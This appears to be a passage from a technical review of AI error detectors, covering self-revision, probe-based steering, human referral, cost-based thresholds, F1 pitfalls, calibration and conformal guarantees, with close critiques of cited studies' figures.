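Withholding flagged answers raises the share of delivered answers that are correct, but it can't raise the number of correct answers. In the running example with 1,000 errors, withholding the 780 flagged answers leaves 9,220, of which 95.7% are correct, up from 90%. With 100 errors, the same detector withholds 198 correct answers to stop 60 wrong ones. Withholding is then justified only if stopping a wrong answer is worth more than 3.3 times as much as delivering a correct one.

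### Asking the model again

A retry can leave a correct answer in place, so it often tolerates more false flags than replacing the label does. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 language models revise their answers to yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics problems and questions about cause and effect. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Two of the combinations show why the results differ so much:

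| | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
| Correct answers spoiled | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
| Break-even precision | 35% | 13% |
| Share of first answers that were wrong | 83% | 11% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Revising every answer is the same as flagging every answer, so the precision of the flags equals the share of answers that are wrong. The larger model had the same repair rate and a much lower damage rate, but it lost accuracy because so few of its answers needed repair. A detector with a precision above 13% would turn this loss into a gain, provided that the repair and damage rates were the same for flagged answers.

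Zhang also trained models to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. The training labels recorded whether revision had helped or harmed. These differ from labels of whether the first answer was wrong, because a wrong answer may stay wrong after a retry. With Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the selective policy brought no gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every test was independent of training.

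Even perfect flags add little if the repair rate is low. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, two models answered mathematics problems with accuracies of 60% and 70%. Retrying only the wrong answers raised each model's accuracy by one percentage point, while retrying every answer lowered it by three. The paper's text attributes the three-point loss to retries triggered by a probe, but its results table lists the loss under "always retry". Using the probe to choose between the first and second answers did not change accuracy. These figures imply an R of about 3% and a D of about 6%, so the break-even precision is roughly 63% for one model and 73% for the other. A good detector could exceed that and still add at most one point.

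In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested five models on four-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. After each first answer, the researchers told the model, always accurately, whether the answer was right, but not what the right answer was. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when the models revised without this feedback.

Tao and colleagues attribute much of this gain to leaving correct answers alone. With the signal, the models kept 97% to 99.9% of their correct answers. Without it, revision lowered the accuracy of four of the five models by 0.9 to 2.2 points, so keeping every first answer would have achieved a seventh to a third of the gain for those four. The models corrected only 17% to 41% of the answers marked wrong. Guessing among the other three options would correct 33%, about twice the rate of Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B.

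In this experiment, no model received a message that its correct answer was wrong, but a false flag would send that message. The high share of correct answers kept therefore doesn't mean that a real detector would do little damage.

It is unclear whether stronger models repair more of their errors. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate of Tao and colleagues' five models, had the highest repair rate. But in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in one round and then stopped improving, while the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 68% after three rounds. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and only 22% of DeepSeek's, and a slip is easier to fix than a misunderstanding of the problem. Most of these models are old, but revision doesn't necessarily help newer ones. GPT-5.2's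 accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1% when it revised its answers to Tao and colleagues' questions without a signal.

### Why a detectable error may be hard to fix

With more than two classes, a flag gives little information about the right answer, and for an open-ended question it rules out only one of many possible answers. Unless the retry adds new information, the model has to find the right answer with the same abilities that produced the wrong one.

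A detector may also succeed by recognizing hard questions, which doesn't help anyone answer them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95 across problems. But when the model answered the same problem several times, the probe's scores for wrong and right answers differed by only 0.55 standard deviations on average. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, that is an AUROC of about 0.65.

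This probably explains why the probe was bad at choosing among answers. At least one of 12 attempts was right on 88% of problems, but the attempt with the lowest error score was right on only 62%. The most common answer was right on 75%.

Finally, a probe can use any pattern that accompanies errors, even one that the later layers don't use to produce the answer. The study compares its probe to a thermometer because the probe can detect errors but not correct them.

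### Altering hidden features

Researchers can change a pattern to test whether it influences the answer. The usual method, steering, adds a vector to the hidden features, often the average difference between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried this on seven language models with 500 trivia questions. They tested six strengths per model, and none corrected a wrong answer.

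Roy and colleagues suggest that the intervention failed because the pattern accompanies errors without causing them, or because changing one layer at one position is too crude. A simpler reason to expect failure is that they used the same vector for every question, so it couldn't specify a different right answer for each.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, steering changed accuracy by −6 to +4 points. Patching, which inserts hidden features from a correct attempt into a new one, did much more harm. Blending the two sets of features equally cut accuracy from 65% to zero in one model and from 33% to 7% in the other. The patching result is weak evidence about the error signal, because features computed for one text may not work in another. Removing only the probe's direction raised the second model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the published percentages suggest this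 was just two more problems out of 15.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested several interventions on 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that required action. They counted the errors the interventions corrected and the correct predictions they broke. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B detected only 45.1% of the hazards, but a linear probe on its hidden features separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%.

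| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B, a model built around named medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts in the same model | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Set hazard-related features in Qwen to their average level in detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steer Qwen toward detected hazards at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
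| The same at strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steer Qwen toward detected hazards at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Suppressing the relevant concepts worked no better than suppressing random ones, so the changes probably came from disturbing the network in general. The third intervention, which used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses hidden features as a longer list of more interpretable ones), changed no outcomes. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the intervention, but a fault that kept it from reaching the network would have produced the same result.

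Strong steering gave the best result, a net gain of 15 hazards, but it left 60 of 79 uncorrected. The table counts lost hazards but not harmless messages that became false alarms, so the true balance may be worse. Basu and colleagues also calculated the steering vector from the same hazards they tested it on, which biases the result in its favor.

The contrast between 98.2% and 45.1% exaggerates how much information the model failed to use. The first figure is an AUROC and the second a detection rate, so their difference is not meaningful. The detection rate also depended on a list of phrases such as "call your doctor", and a better list raised it to 72.9%. The probe may also have had an easy task, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient encounters. A detector that recognized only the source of a message would have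 an AUROC of 0.83.

### When the probe supplies an answer

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) achieved much larger gains with a probe that predicts the right answer itself. Each prompt listed six names, each paired with a different action word, followed by 256 tokens of distracting text and a question about one name. The probe used the hidden features to predict which of the six words was correct. Only when its prediction differed from the model's output did the system intervene, shifting the hidden features from the average for the model's word toward the average for the probe's word and then running the remaining layers.

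| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 14% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 3% |
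| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 6% |

Accuracy rose on all eight models, by an average of 16.8 points. A random shift of the same size repaired only 2% to 18% of errors, so the direction of the shift mattered. The last two columns cover all wrong and correct answers, flagged or not, so they correspond to Vasudev and colleagues' r and d. By their condition, the intervention helps Qwen2.5-14B only if the model is wrong more than 6/(52 + 6), or about 10%, of the time. It was wrong 11% of the time and gained three correct answers out of 400.

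This task differs from the earlier ones in three ways that make repair easier. The right answer was in the prompt, so the model didn't need to recall a fact or work through a problem. The answer was a single token, so one change at one position could determine it, whereas a mathematical solution depends on hundreds of tokens. The probe also selected a target for each question, while Roy and colleagues used one vector for every question. Ravulapalli and colleagues did not rerun the earlier tasks, so we don't know which difference matters most.

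Steering a model toward the correct answer does not always fix its error. With DeepSeek-Coder, it repaired only 18% of errors. A developer who trusts the probe could instead output the probe's answer directly or add it to the prompt. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested the second option on six models and found an average gain of 20.5 points. But OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already 94% accurate in that test, lost 5.3 points, or 2.7 when the system intervened only on flagged answers.

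Steering can also help a little with longer reasoning. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) monitors selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different tokens. If a head's output moves too far in directions associated with errors, the method removes part of that movement and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy from 47.8% to 53.0% on competition mathematics and from 86.0% to 86.7% on school mathematics. Steering with a fixed vector gave 49.8% and 85.5%, respectively.

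### Referring flags to people

A reviewer may know things the model doesn't, so referral can fix errors that a retry can't. But a false flag can persuade a reviewer to reject a correct answer. Much of the evidence comes from radiology, where AI tools flag suspected disease rather than suspected errors, but the reviewer still has to decide whether to believe a warning that may be false.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Ten scans had false flags for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain the flagged spot had no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, that fell to 7 of 30, and their recommendations for follow-up MRI scans rose from 9 to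 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. D can therefore depend on who reviews the flags. The tool also improved the inexperienced readers' detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100%.

A suggested answer can mislead even expert reviewers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that they believed an AI had chosen. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A system that refers flagged cases to reviewers could reduce this risk by hiding its proposed correction until the reviewer has judged the case independently.

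False flags take time as well. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study of head scans in which scans with a false flag took a median of 74 seconds longer to read. At that rate, the 180 false flags in the running example would add 3.7 hours of work. A tool can still save time overall, as it did for Kim and colleagues' readers, whose average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds per scan.

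Reviewers may stop believing true flags after seeing many false ones, which would lower R. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used a tool that flags bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5% found false alerts acceptably rare, and only two said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. Nearly a third (31%) said frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how often radiologists ignored correct alerts.

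*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* provides more direct evidence. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI instead of a person. But they also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

### Measuring R and D before release

R and D vary so much that developers have to measure them on their own system. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) recommends scoring the same examples before and after the action, by the same rule, and counting the changes in each direction. Overall accuracy reflects only the difference between these two counts. In one published test, GPT-4's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it revised its answers. The revision could have spoiled 8 correct answers and repaired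 none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 wrong ones.

1. Run the classifier and detector on labelled examples that neither saw in training, and collect the flagged predictions.
2. Fix every detail of the action, including the prompt and any extra information. In one of Reitich's tests, a language model revised 357 working programs and broke 28 of them. When it also received material written by another model, it broke 100.
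3. Apply each candidate action to every flagged prediction, without using the true labels to decide which ones to change. For referral, have reviewers judge the same cases with and without flags, several weeks apart. Mix true and false flags in the proportion expected in use, since it may affect how far reviewers trust them.
4. Count the wrong predictions repaired and the correct ones spoiled, then calculate R, D and the break-even precision with their margins of error. Suppose an action repairs 300 of 600 true flags and spoils 18 of 180 false ones. Break-even is 17%, but its 95% interval runs from about 11% to 24%. A precision of 77% is clearly high enough, while 23% is not.
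5. Calculate R and D separately for any groups whose proportions may change. Reitich used rates from one set of arithmetic problems to predict accuracy on another. With the same mix of difficulty levels, the average error was 0.8 percentage points. When the new set contained only one level, the error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.
6. Compare each action with doing nothing and with applying the action to every prediction, and include the cost of extra model runs and reviewers' time. Then test the chosen action on fresh examples.

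## Setting the threshold between precision and recall

How far to lower an error detector's threshold depends on the benefit of correcting a wrong prediction and the harm of making a correct one wrong, which the break-even rule treated as equal.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a repair is worth b, a spoiled prediction costs c, and a particular prediction has a probability q of being wrong. The expected value of acting on it is

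qRb − (1 − q)Dc

which is positive when

q > cD/(bR + cD)

If b and c are equal, the right-hand side is the break-even precision. Some actions also have a cost k each time, whether or not the flag is true. The condition then becomes

q > (cD + k)/(bR + cD)

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state that the best threshold is c when a false positive has a loss of c, a missed positive has a loss of 1 − c, and the scores are accurate probabilities. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers scored classifiers by accuracy, which amounts to setting c at 1/2 regardless of how harmful each kind of error is.

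Automatic relabelling usually calls for high precision. Suppose the system uses the earlier replacement label, with an R of 50% and a D of 100%, and spoiling a correct label does three times as much harm as a repair does good, perhaps because staff have already acted on that label. The system should then relabel only if the probability of error exceeds 3/(0.5 + 3), or about 86%.

Referring patients with possible cancer is cheap, so the threshold should favor high recall. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), a clinical guideline from the body that advises the health service in England, generally recommends urgent referral when a patient's symptoms carry at least a 3% risk of cancer. Few recommendations in the previous guideline corresponded to a risk below 5%. NICE lowered the threshold to improve diagnosis, after considering the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of more referrals. It used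 a threshold below 3% for children and young people.

An error detector could use the same threshold to check a classifier that labels symptoms harmless. If referral always finds the cancer and does no harm beyond its cost, R is 100% and D is 0%, so the threshold is k/b. A threshold of 3% therefore means that finding one cancer is worth making about 33 referrals.

The table applies both sets of costs to one hypothetical detector. It extends the running example of 10,000 predictions with 1,000 errors, and the row for 0.45 is the detector from earlier sections. A real classifier would not miss cancer this often, but using the same numbers makes the two cases comparable. Relabelling values are in units of one repair, and referral values are in units of the cost of one referral.

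| Threshold | True flags | False flags | Precision | Precision of added flags | F1 | Value, relabelling | Value, referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 400 | 45 | 90% | 90% | 0.55 | +65 | +12,900 |
| 0.45 | 600 | 180 | 77% | 60% | 0.67 | −240 | +19,200 |
| 0.20 | 750 | 540 | 58% | 29% | 0.66 | −1,245 | +23,700 |
| 0.05 | 900 | 1,800 | 33% | 11% | 0.49 | −4,950 | +27,300 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.18 | −26,500 | +23,300 |

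Of the thresholds shown, 0.75 is best for relabelling and 0.05 is best for referral. The detector is the same in both cases.

### The last flag must break even

As Hegde's retries showed, added flags have to break even on their own, because the condition on q applies to each prediction separately. If spoiling a correct label does only as much harm as repairing a wrong one does good, relabelling breaks even at 67% precision. At a score threshold of 0.45, the detector's precision is 77%, which gives the net gain of 120 found earlier. But the 335 flags added since the first row have a precision of only 60%, so the net gain would be higher without them, at 155.

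In practice the difference can be very large. When Pinelo and colleagues raised the threshold of their original wave classifier from 0.5 to 0.80, precision rose from 19.2% to 46.4%, while recall fell from 96.3% to 81.8%. Their figures imply that the scenes scoring between 0.5 and 0.80 contained about 930 waves and 20,300 false alarms, a precision of 4.4%. The experts who review the flags would have inspected an average of 23 of those scenes for each wave they found. A missed wave matters less in this service because the satellite returns to the same place every 12 days.

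The same pattern appears when several detectors or systems vote. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts audited 160 items that an automatic checker had flagged in at least one of four experimental arms, and 36.9% were true hallucinations. The share was 56.4% among items flagged in all four arms and 25% among those flagged in one or two. If acting on a flag were worthwhile only above 30% precision, the average would appear to justify acting on every flag, even though acting on more than half of them would do net harm.

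Developers can check the lowest-scoring flags by using a labelled calibration set to measure precision in the band of scores just above the threshold. This takes more labelled examples than measuring average precision. A measured precision of 60% has a margin of error of about five points with 335 flags in the band, and about 14 points with 50.

### Why the best F1 can be the wrong target

Many developers choose the threshold with the highest F1. In the table that is 0.45, which loses 240 on relabelling when 0.75 would gain 65. For referral, it gains 8,100 less than the 27,300 available at 0.05. The threshold with the highest F1 is the same for both uses because F1 doesn't include costs.

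The threshold that maximizes F1 follows from its formula, which divides twice the number of correct flags by the number of flags plus the number of actual errors. Adding a flag that has probability q of being correct raises the numerator by 2q on average and the denominator by 1, so it raises F1 only if 2q is greater than the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that with accurate probabilities the best threshold is half of the highest achievable F1.

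Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 0.5. But if spoiling a correct label does as much harm as repairing a wrong one does good, relabelling needs a precision of at least 50% to break even. Maximizing F1 therefore tends to flag too much for relabelling, however good the detector is. SelfChecker chooses its layers by F1, although its alternative labels needed a precision of about 80% or more to break even.

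Lipton and colleagues point out two other odd results of maximizing F1. A detector that gives every prediction the same score gets its best F1 by flagging everything. Whether a prediction is flagged also depends on the others in the batch. A prediction with a 10% chance of error is flagged if all the others are less suspicious. In a large batch where the others each have a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is half that, about 1/3, so the same prediction passes. In a clinic, one patient's referral would depend on who else came in that day.

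F-beta lets developers give recall more or less weight:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × true flags / (flags + β² × errors)

F-beta favors recall when β is above 1 and precision when β is below 1. The argument used for F1 puts the best threshold at F-beta/(1 + β²), which is at most 0.8 when β is 0.5 and at most 0.2 when β is 2. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that the scores don't need to be accurate probabilities for this purpose, as long as they rank predictions in the right order.

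On the detector in the table, common choices of β don't move the threshold far enough. With β = 0.5, the best threshold is still 0.45, which scores 0.73 against 0.72 for a threshold of 0.75. With β = 2, the best threshold is 0.20, while referral should use 0.05. Some value of β would reproduce any given cost threshold, but that value depends on the detector's performance, so it is simpler to use the costs directly.

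### Floors, budgets and two actions

Developers who can't agree on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm often set a floor on precision or recall instead. With a precision floor, they choose the lowest threshold that keeps precision above a value such as 80%. This makes sense if reviewers would stop trusting a less precise detector. But setting the floor at the break-even precision allows too many flags, because precision is an average over all flags, including those near the threshold that aren't worth reviewing. Pinelo and colleagues set a recall floor of 80% and then seek the highest precision, which suits a service where experts have little time and most missed cases will appear again.

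With a fixed review budget, the number of cases reviewers can handle sets the threshold. If they can handle 445, the system sends them the 445 cases with the highest scores, and the threshold is the lowest score on that list. Only the ranking matters, and Flores and colleagues recommend precision among the top K cases as one suitable measure. The budget is a maximum, though, because on a day with few errors the last cases on the list may not be worth reviewing.

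A system with two actions needs two thresholds. Suppose a two-class classifier's label can be flipped automatically or sent to a reviewer. A repair is worth 1, a spoiled label costs 1 and a review costs 0.2. The reviewer corrects 90% of wrong labels and spoils 5% of correct ones. The expected values are

- flip: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1
- review: 0.9q − 0.05(1 − q) − 0.2 = 0.95q − 0.25

Review is the best action when a prediction's error probability is between 26% and 71%. The system should accept predictions below that range and flip those above it. Without the option of review, flipping would break even at 50%.

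Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, choose two thresholds with a statistical guarantee and leave the uncertain cases between them undecided. Their method limits the error rate in each true class among the decided cases. They tested it on data used to predict reoffending, with both limits set at 25%. It typically kept both error rates below 25%, while a conventional method that had to classify everyone kept one below the limit but left the other well above it.

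For an error detector, these limits would apply to the false-positive rate and the share of errors missed, both among decided cases. They would still hold if the base error rate changed, as long as the scores within each class kept the same distribution. They don't limit the share of flags that are false, which also depends on the base error rate.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Comparing a score with a cost threshold makes sense only if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that among predictions with a score of 0.7, about 70% are wrong. Many detectors' scores aren't calibrated. For instance, if training gave errors the ninefold weight described earlier, a rule that relabels predictions scoring above 0.86 would relabel some that are wrong only about 40% of the time.

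Recalibration on labelled examples can correct this. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) studies the related task of finding wrong labels in training data. Calibration on a small set of correctly labelled examples significantly improved every detector tested, and even a calibration set with some wrong labels did no significant harm.

Calibration normally keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve precision at a fixed recall, as Pinelo and colleagues point out. Nor does it change which predictions are reviewed under a fixed budget. Developers can also skip calibration by trying several thresholds on labelled examples and keeping the one that yields the highest measured value. They need it when costs vary from case to case, because a single threshold then no longer fits every prediction.

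Proving that a detector is calibrated is hard. *T-Cal* (2022) shows that if the gap between scores and true error rates can be any continuous function of the score, no test can reliably detect a gap from a finite sample. A test that wrongly rejects calibrated models 5% of the time would miss some badly calibrated models at least 95% of the time. Grouping scores into bands avoids this problem, but only by checking the average gap within each band.

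### Limits on knowing the probability for one input

Barber (2020) proves a more basic limit in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* Suppose a method gives an interval for each new input's probability of a positive label, and guarantees that the interval contains the true probability 90% of the time for every possible data distribution. If inputs never repeat, the average length of these intervals has a minimum that doesn't depend on the number of examples.

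To see why, imagine two classifiers. The first has a 10% chance of error on every input. The second is always wrong on a scattered tenth of inputs and always right on the rest. If each input appears only once, their data look identical. An interval valid for both must allow for 10% and also for 0% or 100%. Barber's formula gives a minimum average length of 50 percentage points here. If the chance of error were 50% on every input, the minimum would be 90 points.

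Developers could avoid the limit by assuming that similar inputs have similar error probabilities. *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees* (Sammut, 2025) argues that this assumption usually fails for classifiers. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. The most accurate rule switches class at 0, but the classifier switches at 0.5. Its answer is wrong 73% of the time just below 0.5 and 27% of the time just above it.

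Developers can partly answer this objection because they know where their own classifier switches from one predicted class to another. Sammut also shows that, with two classes, the error probability is as smooth as the underlying class probability away from the switch. Developers could therefore assume smoothness separately within each predicted class. They still couldn't confirm this assumption from the data, and with thousands of features, few examples would be close enough to help.

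The alternative is to estimate an error rate for a group of inputs instead of for each one. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that intervals can shrink as data accumulate if the number of distinct groups is small enough. Sammut sorts inputs into groups by their output probabilities. If a group contains N calibration examples, the interval is its measured error rate plus or minus

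√(ln(2/α)/(2N))

where α is the permitted chance of being wrong. For a 95% interval, this is 14 points with 100 examples and 4 points with 1,000. More groups give a more detailed picture but leave fewer examples in each.

Sammut's detector flags a group if the top of its interval reaches the threshold. This gives it at least a 95% chance of flagging a group whose true error rate is at or above the threshold, which favours recall over precision. If the classifier gets 10 of a group's 100 examples wrong, the interval reaches 24%, so a threshold of 20% flags the whole group even though its measured error rate is only 10%. For relabelling, a developer should use the bottom of the interval instead. With 100 examples and a break-even error rate of 67%, the measured error rate would have to exceed 80% to justify relabelling the group.

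The guarantee reduced ranking quality only slightly. In six tests on image classifiers, the AUROC was 0.4 to 1.9 points below that of Doctor, an existing score without a guarantee.

The cost rule is still useful despite Barber's theorem. When a prediction's group is all that is known about it, acting on the group's error rate is the best available policy. The rule maximizes value over the group as a whole, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular prediction is wrong.

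### Error correctors with guarantees

An earlier method, from *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), reduces a classifier's hidden features to one number for each prediction. It then sets a threshold for each predicted class that rejects a chosen share of the known errors. A theorem guarantees minimum values for recall and for the share of correct predictions that the method accepts.

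Developers can calculate the minimum recall in advance from the number of known errors and the share of them they choose to reject. With 288 known errors and a threshold that rejects 92% of them, recall on new data is at least 81%. With 45 known errors and a threshold that rejects 78%, the minimum is only 54%.

Tyukin and colleagues tested the method on a network that sorts photographs of broken Roman pottery into five types. The method rejected 730 of 887 test decisions. Of the 157 it accepted, 69% were correct, compared with about 42% of all decisions. Their figures imply that it rejected roughly 465 of 515 errors but also 265 of 370 correct decisions. Its precision in detecting errors was therefore 64%, barely above the 58% that rejecting decisions at random would achieve.

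In two of the five classes, the corrector accepted more errors than the limit allowed, 58% against a limit of 39% and 73% against a limit of 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to small samples, since these classes had only 12 and 15 errors in the test. Another possible cause is that they used the same images to choose both the one-number summaries and the thresholds, which breaks an assumption of the theorem.

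### MERA: no action without a proven gain

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) presents MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), a method for language models that combines detection, correction and a statistical test. MERA trains a linear probe at each layer to predict the model's error, defined as one minus the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the predicted error is above a threshold α, MERA makes the smallest change to the hidden features that lowers the prediction to α.

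For hidden features h and probe weights w, the predicted error is w·h. The change is

v = ((α − w·h)/‖w‖²) w  if w·h > α, and v = 0 otherwise

Suppose w is (0.3, 0.4), h is (1, 1) and α is 0.2. The predicted error is 0.7, and ‖w‖² is 0.25. The multiplier is (0.2 − 0.7)/0.25 = −2, so v is (−0.6, −0.8). The new features are (0.4, 0.2), and their predicted error is 0.2, which equals α. The paper also gives a shorter formula that takes the larger of zero and the multiplier. That formula has the wrong sign, because it would leave the features in this example unchanged and would raise any predicted error below α up to α. A correct implementation of MERA needs the version used in this example.

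The threshold α therefore controls both when MERA acts and how strongly. To choose it, Hedström and colleagues try ten values on a calibration set and measure the change in accuracy for each. This takes account of repairs and damage together, so they don't need calibrated error probabilities or separate estimates of R and D. They keep only values whose gain exceeds

√(ln(2K/δ)/(2N))

where K is the number of values tried, N is the number of calibration examples and δ is the permitted chance of a mistake, here 1%. Among those values, they use the one with the largest gain. If none passes, MERA leaves the model alone.

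The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to differ from its true value by chance. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that each example contributes a number between 0 and 1. That is true of accuracy, but the change in accuracy on each example can be −1 (spoiled), 0 or 1 (repaired). This range is twice as wide, so the required gain should be twice as large.

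| Calibration examples | Required gain, as published | Required gain, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.3 points | 24.7 points |
| 5,000 | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |

Hedström and colleagues used 210 or 250 examples, so even the published rule would reject most useful corrections. A sign test, which looks only at the answers that changed, would reject fewer of them. Suppose a correction repairs 20 of 250 answers and spoils 4, a gain of 6.4 percentage points. If repairs and damage were equally likely, a result at least this good would occur less than once in 1,000 trials. After allowing for ten attempts, the chance is still below 1%, so the correction would pass.

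The experiments covered six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, five tasks and two ways of reading the answer, or 60 settings in all. MERA improved accuracy in 24, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it slightly in 2. It improved only 3 of the 24 settings that used multiple-choice exam questions. (A second table of results lists losses of 2 and 4 points in two settings that the main table gives as unchanged.)

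Some of the gains were large, but steering may have done little more than move the models toward the most common label. One model's accuracy at sorting text messages into spam and genuine rose from 10.8% to about 89%. Its starting accuracy was far worse than guessing between two classes, and reversing every answer would have given 89.2%. When the researchers read answers from the last token of the prompt, all three models that improved on this task ended near 89%, and the most common label makes up 86.4% of that dataset. On yes-or-no questions about financial news, all six ended between 66% and 69%, and the most common label makes up 67.5%. The comparisons don't include a rule that always gives the most common label, which would have tested this explanation.

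Some smaller gains are hard to reconcile with the stated test. One model's accuracy on financial sentiment rose from 90% to 92%, but the test requires a gain of 12.3 points, and even perfect accuracy would have added only 10. The model could have been less accurate on the calibration examples, but probably not by enough to make a 12.3-point gain possible. The reported results may therefore come from a looser rule than the one in the paper, and they are weak evidence for how the stated rule performs.

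### Limiting the share of false flags

Some recent methods limit the share of flags that are false, which is one minus the precision. *GridAnchor* (2026) checks statements that AI agents make while running an energy system and automatically replaces the ones it flags. It first converts each statement's score into a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of correct calibration examples that look at least as suspicious. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the m statements, with q as the permitted share of false flags. The procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most qj/m, and flags the statements with the j smallest p-values.

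Suppose a system checks 1,000 predictions and allows 20% of its flags to be false. To flag 50 predictions, it needs 50 p-values of at most 0.01. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples, so the system needs at least 99 calibration examples that the classifier got right. To flag only 10 predictions, it would need at least 499 such examples, because the p-values would have to be at most 0.002. The method doesn't need examples of errors to set the cut-off.

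The guarantee assumes that the statements are independent, but statements about the same moment in an energy system aren't. *GridAnchor* describes the result as a rationale for the design instead of a strict guarantee.

The limit also applies to an average over many batches, and a batch with no flags counts as 0% false. A detector that raised flags in only one batch out of five, all of them false, would satisfy a 20% limit even though its precision was zero. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share of false discoveries instead of its average.

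When recall matters more, developers can limit the share of errors missed. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for fire alarms and describes a related method that sets the threshold from the ranked scores of one class. If the threshold is the fifth-lowest score among 100 held-out errors, the detector misses four of them, and the developer can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most 10%.

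Another option is to set the threshold to limit the error rate among unflagged predictions. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) does this for models that draw a box around the object a sentence describes. With 400 labelled examples and a 10% limit, it found a valid threshold in 98% of trials with one model and left 81% of boxes unflagged on average. The error rate among unflagged boxes exceeded the limit in 2.1% of trials.

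All these guarantees require the calibration examples to resemble the cases the system handles in use. When the same study set thresholds on one image collection and applied them to another, with a limit of 8%, two of its three models exceeded the limit, one in 68% of trials and the other in 78%.

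## Measuring precision and recall after deployment

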